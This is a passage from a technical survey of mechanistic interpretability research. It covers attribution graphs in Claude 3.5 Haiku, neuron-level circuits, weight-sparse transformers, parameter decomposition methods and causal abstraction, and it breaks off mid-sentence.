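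Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers first convert each edge into a share of its target's total input, ignoring signs. In the example, Texas has a share of 0.5. If a Dallas feature supplies 0.6 of the input to Texas, the path from Dallas through Texas to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Adding up all paths from a node to the answer gives that node's influence. If A is the matrix of shares, these sums are the entries of

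A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. The graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand. The simple diagrams in the papers show these groups and leave out parts the researchers consider necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

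A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test the graph by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They usually set each feature in a group to a negative multiple of its original activation, because setting the features to zero often has too little effect. They apply the change over a range of layers and let the rest of the model run on the changed activations.

If the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas, suppressing the Dallas features will weaken the Texas features almost automatically, because the same fixed weights produce both the edge and the drop. Whether the later steps also change is a stronger test, and Lindsey and colleagues put most trust in changes to the model's answer. They labelled and grouped the features before running the tests. However, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect,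 so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state and then look up its capital. The attribution graph shows the second process. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin".

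Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group in turn:

| Suppressed group | Effect on other groups | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fall; "say a capital" hardly changes | capitals of other states |
| Capital | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall; Texas hardly changes | not reported here |
| Say a capital | "say Austin" falls | something other than a capital |

The swap experiment is more convincing. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed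 a stronger intervention.

Besides the two-step route, the graph has direct edges from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to combine reasoning with a memorised shortcut. The experiments show that the intermediate step can control the answer, but they don't measure how much of the answer normally depends on it.

### A planned rhyme and a sum

When asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". Suppressing them at other tokens had no effect.

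The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second line in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases, often rewriting the whole line to suit it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and can't tell whether the model plans only some of the time or the transcoder misses some plans. This case is good evidence for exploring a model without a fixed hypothesis, since the researchers' first guess was wrong.

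For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel routes. One estimates the total at around 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in that column would have given 92. When asked how it got its answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

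The feature for "6 plus 9" also appears outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the publication year 1995 from volume 36 and the journal's founding around 1960. Replacing this feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. A single graph can therefore lead researchers to a component with a much wider role.

Addition also yielded a small general result. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so if each number contributes separately,

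input for (1, 4) + input for (2, 3) = input for (1, 3) + input for (2, 4).

A feature that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The network therefore needs intermediate features for particular pairs, like the one for "6 plus 9", as does any other network with the same structure.

Ameisen and colleagues could also use the weights between addition features to map addition in general, without choosing a prompt, because they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, features for totals ending in 5 receive input from those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But when the researchers looked only at ordinary text, they had mislabelled several of these features, such as mistaking the "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. Labels for vaguer concepts are probably less reliable, because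 nobody can check them as thoroughly.

### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the graph doesn't explain where error terms come from, even though they affect other nodes. When the researchers studied the model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

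The method also can't explain why the model attends to particular words, because it holds attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended to it. Elhage and colleagues had explained this for tiny models in 2021, so the new method explains less than the old one on this example.

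The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know why that group was inactive.

Transcoders can also split one concept into many narrow features, which makes it hard to generalise from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features.

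The researchers also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are useful for identifying which features matter, but less reliable for tracing long chains of events.

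Ameisen and colleagues say the remaining goal is to find understandable units joined by understandable connections that hold for all inputs. They say their graphs fall short because each is valid only locally. Other researchers can test the method on open models with a public version announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). According to Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, several groups have since built their own.

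### Why a head attends where it does

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the missing account of attention. An attention score depends on the streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs:

contribution of a pair = activation of *f* × activation of *g* × (*f*ᵀ W_QK *g*),

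where *f* is a feature's direction at the current position and *g* one at the earlier position. Bias and error terms make up the rest. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the two positions. They also generally tended to attend to names. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the "Sally" position for these heads only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

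When the model answered a yes-or-no question about a banana's colour, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour was right, and others did so if it was wrong. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question. Changing the heads' input from "yellow" to "red" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

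The weights offer some evidence that this holds beyond one prompt. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the heads that respond to a match and negative for those that respond to a mismatch. Kamath and colleagues still don't know how many kinds of question these heads can check. Their method also explains each score separately, although the softmax makes the attention on each position depend on the scores of all positions. They replaced the transcoders with autoencoders on the residual stream to keep track of individual heads, so the effects through MLPs are no longer linear.

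### The Texas circuit in ordinary neurons

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Arora and colleagues at Stanford University and the research group Transluce asked whether researchers need transcoders.

Earlier comparisons had often measured the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also changed their scoring method to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the current input, then calculates every neuron's effect in one backward pass. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched circuits made of autoencoder features.

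This doesn't directly contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found neurons worse than transcoders on all their measures. Their comparison removed neurons with weak activations. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's team never ran the same tracing method on neurons in place of transcoder features.

Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made it name the capitals of other states.

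Two companies' models solve the problem in very similar steps, which is evidence for universality, at least at this coarse level. But Arora and colleagues knew the six groups beforehand and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons, so the close match partly results from their selection. The interventions are better evidence because they could have failed.

They also tested one of the "say a capital" neurons on 50 questions about different cities. Adjusting this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. This result covers a type of question rather than one prompt, although the team still traced a separate circuit for each question. Full circuits remain too large for people to read. Even for subject–verb agreement, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. The same group's *ADAG* (2026) describes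 such graphs automatically.

### Two features for green

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it and the words it promotes. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that look almost identical by these criteria. Both respond to "green" and promote green-related words. When the model is asked about the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changes its answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

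The difference lies in what the features connect to. The fixed weights between features are misleading by themselves, because a large weight has no effect if the two features are never active together. The team therefore used an adjusted weight that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced:

adjusted weight = weight × average of (source × target activation) ÷ average target activation.

If the weight is 3 but the source and target features are never active together, the result is 0. If the weight is 1 and the source has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active, the result is 2. A source that always suppresses its target also gets 0, so the formula doesn't detect this kind of inhibition.

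By this measure, the green feature that affected the answer connects to features for naming colours. The other green feature connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that specify colours on web pages. The researchers therefore asked for the hex value of green while suppressing this second feature, and the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. A language model ranked the candidates in each group. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing gives 0.5 on average, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activates each feature. Adding the words each feature promotes improved the score slightly, to 0.446, and also adding the downstream connections improved it to 0.355.

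The ordinary labels were barely better than guessing on these deliberately difficult cases, and connections helped only a little. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, but it is a step towards general claims because the adjusted weights summarise behaviour over many texts and can be used to predict which feature will matter on a new prompt.

### Counting characters along a curve

The most general account came from studying how a model predicts line breaks in text of limited width. The model must count the characters so far in the line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) started with an attribution graph for one such prompt, then studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on many texts with line widths from 15 to 150 characters.

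The researchers found ten features that respond to overlapping ranges of the character count, much as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to overlapping ranges of orientation. The average residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 lies along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation. The researchers call this curve a manifold, and the ten features work like markers along it.

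Some attention heads use the curve to detect the end of a line. The model has a similar curve for line width, and W_QK rotates one against the other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. Each head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when only a few characters remain. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. Later in the model, the space left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

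Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. On one prompt, replacing the count in those dimensions also changed whether the model broke the line. The same rotation works for every width, so this is a rule for the task rather than a description of one answer. But Gurnee and colleagues left out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

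They also explain the curve's shape. Ideally, each count would have a direction similar to those of its neighbours and at right angles to all the others, but that would take many dimensions. Squeezing the directions into a few dimensions makes the similarity between counts fall below zero a little way along the curve and then rise again, so the curve ripples. In a simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere formed the same kind of ripples when each point attracted its neighbours and repelled all the others. Other researchers had already found similar shapes for colours, dates and years. Olah had also predicted ripples in InceptionV1's curve detectors before Liv Gorton observed them.

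This is closer to a general theory than anything in the attribution graphs, because it derives a structure from a principle and applies to both text and images. It doesn't predict which quantities a model will learn to represent or which heads will use them.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open models, using 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The curve appeared clearly in Llama, Qwen, Gemma 2 and Pythia models, but less clearly in GPT-2. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent of line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7 per cent for the much larger GPT-2-XL. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to differences in training data. The layer where the count was easiest to read came later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and was never one of the first two. T-Tech measured the curve without intervening on it, so its results support a common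 representation but don't show that these models use the same rotating heads.

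## Models trained or taken apart to have simpler circuits

An ordinary language model can use a large, tangled circuit even for a behaviour as simple as subject–verb agreement. Researchers at OpenAI responded by training models to have simpler circuits. Another group, first at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, splits the weights of already trained models into simpler parts.

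### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every entry, or channel, of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with few nonzero weights, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest. Each neuron in these models connects to only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels.

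After each ordinary training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of weights it can keep falls gradually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The models also keep only about a quarter of their activations at each point. They learned from Python code that other language models had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

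Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they attach an on/off switch to every node. Their nodes are very small: one neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or one channel that a layer reads or writes. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation. A program then adjusts the switches to minimise

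loss on the task + *k* × number of nodes left on,

where *k* sets the price of each node. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Part of this difference arises because Gao and colleagues mainly measure size in edges. Pruning removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes then counts as an edge. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from 20 channels have 200 edges, even if most of those weights hardly matter.

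The comparison doesn't depend on whether Cammarata is right that most neurons in dense models are legible, because legible neurons can still have thousands of connections.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. The sparse model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, by comparison, consists of 26 whole attention heads with almost 200,000 weights each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes four steps:

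1. One residual channel carries the opening double quotation mark, and another carries the single one.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these and write to two more channels. Channel 985 is positive for either mark, so it detects quotation marks. Channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. In a later attention layer, head 82 reads channel 985 into its key and channel 460 into its value. Its query at the last token is always the same positive number. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, whatever text lies in between, and copies its type.
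4. The head writes the result to a fifth channel, 83, which the model uses to predict the matching mark.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works for strings of different lengths. Suppose the opening mark is a single mark, with a type of −1 and an attention score of 4, and four other tokens each have a score of 0. The opening mark gets *e*⁴ ÷ (*e*⁴ + 4), or 93 per cent of the attention, and the head outputs −0.93. With 100 other tokens, the output shrinks to −0.35 but is still negative, so the model still predicts a single mark.

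Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output did.

The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which are part of the circuit. Because there are so few, the researchers think they could have found this circuit from the weights alone, without first choosing a task. They studied only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day.

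### Counting brackets by averaging

A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. If the average is above a threshold, the model outputs two closing brackets.

The circuit averages open brackets over the tokens instead of counting them, which suggests inputs that the model would get wrong. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But an unmatched bracket in a comment before the flat list raises its average to nearly 0.2, and lengthening the nested list to 40 tokens lowers its average to 0.05, so the model then gets both wrong.

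Both tricks worked on the real model. It closed too few brackets on long nested lists, and its errors tracked the activation of the channel that stores the average. These results support the researchers' account much better than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used that account to predict mistakes on new kinds of input.

This circuit is also harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

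### A stricter ablation, but not the strictest

Gao and colleagues ablate a node by setting it to its average activation over the whole pretraining distribution. Because this average covers all kinds of code, it preserves no information specific to the task, unlike Wang and colleagues' averages over similar sentences, so the circuit has to supply that information itself.

Mean ablation was a stricter test than activation patching between paired prompts would have been. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name, which mean ablation reveals. The researchers also ran the opposite test and ablated only the circuit, which severely damaged performance on the task.

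The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, however. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the part of the test that uses random activations much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Some nodes also carry information in their exact strength, so activations with the same supposed meaning aren't always interchangeable. After pruning, the team also rescales the circuit's output to improve its predictions, but they aren't sure this is justified.

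### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable dense ones.

For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In the models they trained, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that much wider networks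 would remove it.

### Do ordinary models use the same circuits?

A circuit in a specially trained model might be a product of the special training. Gao and colleagues reply that transformers may learn the same circuit motifs whether sparse or dense. If so, researchers could use sparse models as capable as GPT-3 to learn what to look for in larger dense models. They call this plausible and offer preliminary evidence.

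Sparse and dense models predict poorly on largely the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as the losses of two dense models that started from different random weights. This is weak evidence about circuits, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

The long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is more specific evidence of a shared circuit, because the attack came from studying the sparse circuit. But long lists could also cause errors in models that count in other ways, so the shared mistake doesn't establish that the models share a circuit.

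The most direct attempt uses bridges, which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. There is a bridge before every attention and MLP block, with an encoder from dense to sparse and a decoder back. The researchers train the bridges together with the sparse model to meet three requirements:

- Translated activations should match the other model's real ones.
- The sparse model should reproduce the dense model's predictions when it takes over partway through from translated dense activations.
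- The dense model should do the same when it takes over from translated sparse activations.

In one test, Gao and colleagues gave the sparse and dense models, each with four layers, a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's quotation-type channel to its value for a single mark, then translated that change into the dense model, whose probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In another test, they changed a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which doesn't. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

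These tests show that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark and that this representation affects its answer, but not that the dense model computes or uses it through the same connections as the sparse model. Training also pushed the sparse model to imitate this particular dense model, so the result is weak evidence about sparse models trained alone.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested Gao's coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. Many of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of the dense models. So even if a dense model carries out the same steps as a sparse one, researchers can't expect to find them by matching weights one by one. They would first need a better way to divide the dense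 model's weights.

### Splitting weights into components

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed such a division. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be scattered over many neurons and layers, mixed with weights for other facts. Braun and colleagues treat all the network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for a component of that list that stores only this fact. Removing the component should change the network's output only when the output depends on the fact.

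Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), learns a set of components, each as long as the full list of weights. It minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the difference between the original weights and the sum of all the components
- the difference between the original output and the output with only the *k* most important components for that input
- the complexity of the components in use, which is lower if they involve fewer layers and matrices of lower rank.

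A matrix of rank one is the simplest kind, because it reads a single direction in the activations and writes to a single direction.

APD was too expensive for anything but toy networks, since every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to choose *k* in advance, and the method relied on gradients to estimate importance, which can be misleading. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems with a method known as SPD. It divides each weight matrix into pieces of rank one:

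W ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u_C* *v_C*ᵀ.

Piece *c* reads the activations along *v_c* and writes along *u_c*. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so each feature in superposition can have its own piece.

For every input, small auxiliary networks predict how important each piece is, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. The training program then multiplies each piece by a random number between its *g* and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 stays intact, while a piece with *g* = 0 may shrink by any amount. The quantity to minimise is

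loss = weight error + *β*₁ × output error + *β*₂ × layerwise output error + *β*₃ × sum of *gᵖ*.

The weight error is the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrices. The output errors measure how much the random shrinking changes the network's output when applied to all layers at once or to one layer at a time. The last term, where *p* is a positive constant, rewards the program for treating pieces as unimportant, and the output errors penalise it for doing so wrongly.

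The random amounts matter because pieces can cancel each other out. If two pieces contribute 3 and −3 to the output, removing both doesn't change the output, so they look unimportant. Multiplying them by 0.9 and 0.2 instead gives 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, which shows that the output depends on both.

### Toy networks with known answers

Both teams tested their methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The simplest compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

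output = ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*).

W has two rows and five columns. Each column represents one feature, and the columns point to the corners of a pentagon. If the features rarely occur together, usually only one column matters at a time, so the right decomposition has five pieces, one for each column. Standard matrix methods can't find them, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces. SPD was given 20 pieces. It recovered the five columns and shrank the other 15 pieces to almost nothing.

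| Toy network | Expected parts | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | 5 | correct directions, about 11% too short | correct, within 1% |
| The same, plus a matrix that leaves its input unchanged | 5 + 2 | failed | found all 7 |
| 100 functions computed by 50 neurons | 100 in the input matrix, unclear in the output matrix | 100 in each matrix | 100 in the input matrix, one block in the output matrix |

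The second network has an extra matrix to test for a weakness of transcoders, which can keep splitting even a trivial step into finer features. SPD doesn't benefit from such splitting because its pieces must add up to the original weights.

The third network is a less convincing test of SPD than it looks. It is trained to compute *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs, so each function has to share neurons with others. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure what the right answer was for the output matrix. Braun and colleagues had found a separate component for each function there, while SPD found 50 pieces that always act together. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the SPD result and blame the earlier one on a bad choice of *k*. They may well be right, but they used SPD to decide what the mechanism was instead of checking SPD against a known mechanism.

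SPD also handled versions of this network with the neurons spread over two or three layers, whereas APD struggled with more than two. Goodfire's team acknowledged in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* that they had tested SPD only where they knew what to look for. They also still needed a way to group the pieces into complete mechanisms.

### From toys to a small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the group's approach to a whole language model. They trained an ordinary dense transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small, and decomposed all its matrices except those that convert tokens to and from the residual stream.

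Their new method, VPD, adds an adversary to the random shrinking. For each batch of text, a program searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage, and the pieces are then trained to limit that damage. Another new term in the loss favours pieces that are important on fewer inputs, because the researchers had seen single pieces take part in two unrelated computations.

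VPD could use 38,912 pieces but needed only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the loss with different pieces in place. They also worked out how early in its training the original model had reached the same loss:

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
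| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 pieces therefore reproduce a much weaker model, one with about an eighth of the training. What the original model learned after that point depends partly on pieces that VPD labels unimportant.

The adversary also does much more damage when it searches for longer. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the predictions barely resembled the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not resist every possible attack, but they don't consider this decomposition robust to long searches.

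At first, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the team trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, though VPD's results depended less on which objective they used.

Its clearest advantage is in attention, which transcoders leave out. Many of the pieces in attention layers span several heads, and the team could describe what they do together, such as attending to the previous token. The team also traced circuits for closing brackets and for choosing between "his" and "her", and used what they learned to edit one of the model's behaviours by hand. Because the model is an ordinary dense one, these circuits avoid the main objection to Gao's, but they are only as reliable as the decomposition.

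Scaling the method further requires a great deal of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce this by decomposing only what the model uses for chosen inputs, which can range from a single prompt to a large subtask. One large component handles everything else. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that deals with CSS, the language for styling web pages, and also worked with a 12-layer model. Because this approach does not decompose the whole model, researchers again have to choose a behaviour before they can look for its circuit.

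## What the cases share, and what a general theory would still need

The seven bodies of work differ in how much behaviour they explain and how severely researchers have tested the explanations. The last column of the table is for predictions that came from a theory of how networks learn or store information, not from a circuit already found.

| Case | Network | What the claim covers | Strongest check | Found elsewhere? | Formation explained? | New prediction from theory |
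|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detectors | InceptionV1 | A few families of neurons | Hand-built curve detectors that work | Features yes, circuits hardly tested | No | Ripples in the curve detectors |
| Induction heads | Two layers for the full circuit, up to 13 billion parameters for the behaviour | Repeated text | Steps read from the weights; a changed architecture that altered when the behaviour appeared | Behaviour yes, through more than one circuit | Yes, on artificial data | Early attention to tokens an odd distance back |
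| Modular addition | One layer, 512 neurons | All 12,769 sums | A formula for 95% of the variance in the scores | Waves yes, algorithm varies | Yes, in two-layer networks | Order of learning, loss at each step, width needed |
| Proofs and exact accounts | From 10 parameters to small transformers | Usually every input | Proof or exact calculation | In about half of 100 similar networks | Only why some representations are commoner | None |
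| Indirect object | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | One type of sentence | Interventions whose effects fit a formula | Yes, in Pythia models | No | None |
| Traced answers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mostly one answer to one prompt | Changed features that change the answer | Similar steps in Llama | No | None |
| Simplified models | Up to tens of millions of weights | Chosen tasks, mostly in code | Correctly predicted mistakes | Weak evidence | No | None |

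Researchers have made claims about every possible input only for very small networks with simple tasks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they usually explain one answer at a time. Induction heads also appear in much larger models, but there researchers have confirmed only the behaviour, not the circuit.

Theorists have explained how a circuit forms in only two cases, and in both they could write down the training data exactly. Researchers found each circuit before theorists explained it, and Simon and colleagues cite both cases as examples of interpretability research prompting new theory. These cases also supply most of the new predictions, and their theories predicted details that nobody could have learned by examining the finished circuits.

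Researchers have also made good predictions without any theory of training. They used the indirect-object circuit and the bracket-averaging circuit to work out how to make each model fail. Those predictions concern models that someone had already analyzed, whereas a general theory would have to make predictions about a model before anyone analyzes it. Such a theory would need agreed definitions, a way to choose between rival explanations, an account of why circuits form, and a method for combining many small findings into a claim about a whole model.

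### What it means to implement an algorithm

Researchers say that a transformer "adds by rotating" or that GPT-2 "discards the repeated name", but they have no shared formal definition of such statements. The most developed proposal is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask what makes a simple algorithm a faithful simplification of a network's low-level detail rather than a "just-so" story. Their framework describes activation patching, path patching, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders in one mathematical language.

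Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. They also describe a small network, built by hand, whose first four neurons compute

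ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

The first two neurons are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they represent the algorithm's first comparison. The other two represent the second comparison.

Suppose the input is 1, 1, 1, 0. The neurons output 0, 0, 1, 0, and the answer is "no", because only the first pair match. Now replace the last two activations with those from an input whose second pair do match, which are both zero. In the algorithm, changing the second comparison to "match" turns the answer into "yes". If the network implements the algorithm, its answer must change in the same way. The general condition is that, for every permitted change,

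translation of (network after the change) = algorithm after the translated change.

In practice researchers report the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Trained networks are less tidy than this one. When Geiger's group examined a network that had learned the puzzle, they could not find separate sets of neurons for the two comparisons until they rotated the activations, which means reading the layer along new directions instead of neuron by neuron. So the definition has to allow some translation of the activations before matching them to the algorithm, and whether they match then depends on which translations it allows.

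Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem has some conditions, which the team considers mild:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
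- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

If a layer's activations identify the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute from them whatever the algorithm would have computed at that point. The translation then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm with a single internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear translation, this algorithm agreed perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model only began to solve the task around step 3,000 of training, yet an eight-layer translation scored almost perfectly at every step. Linear translations scored almost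 perfectly only in the fully trained model.

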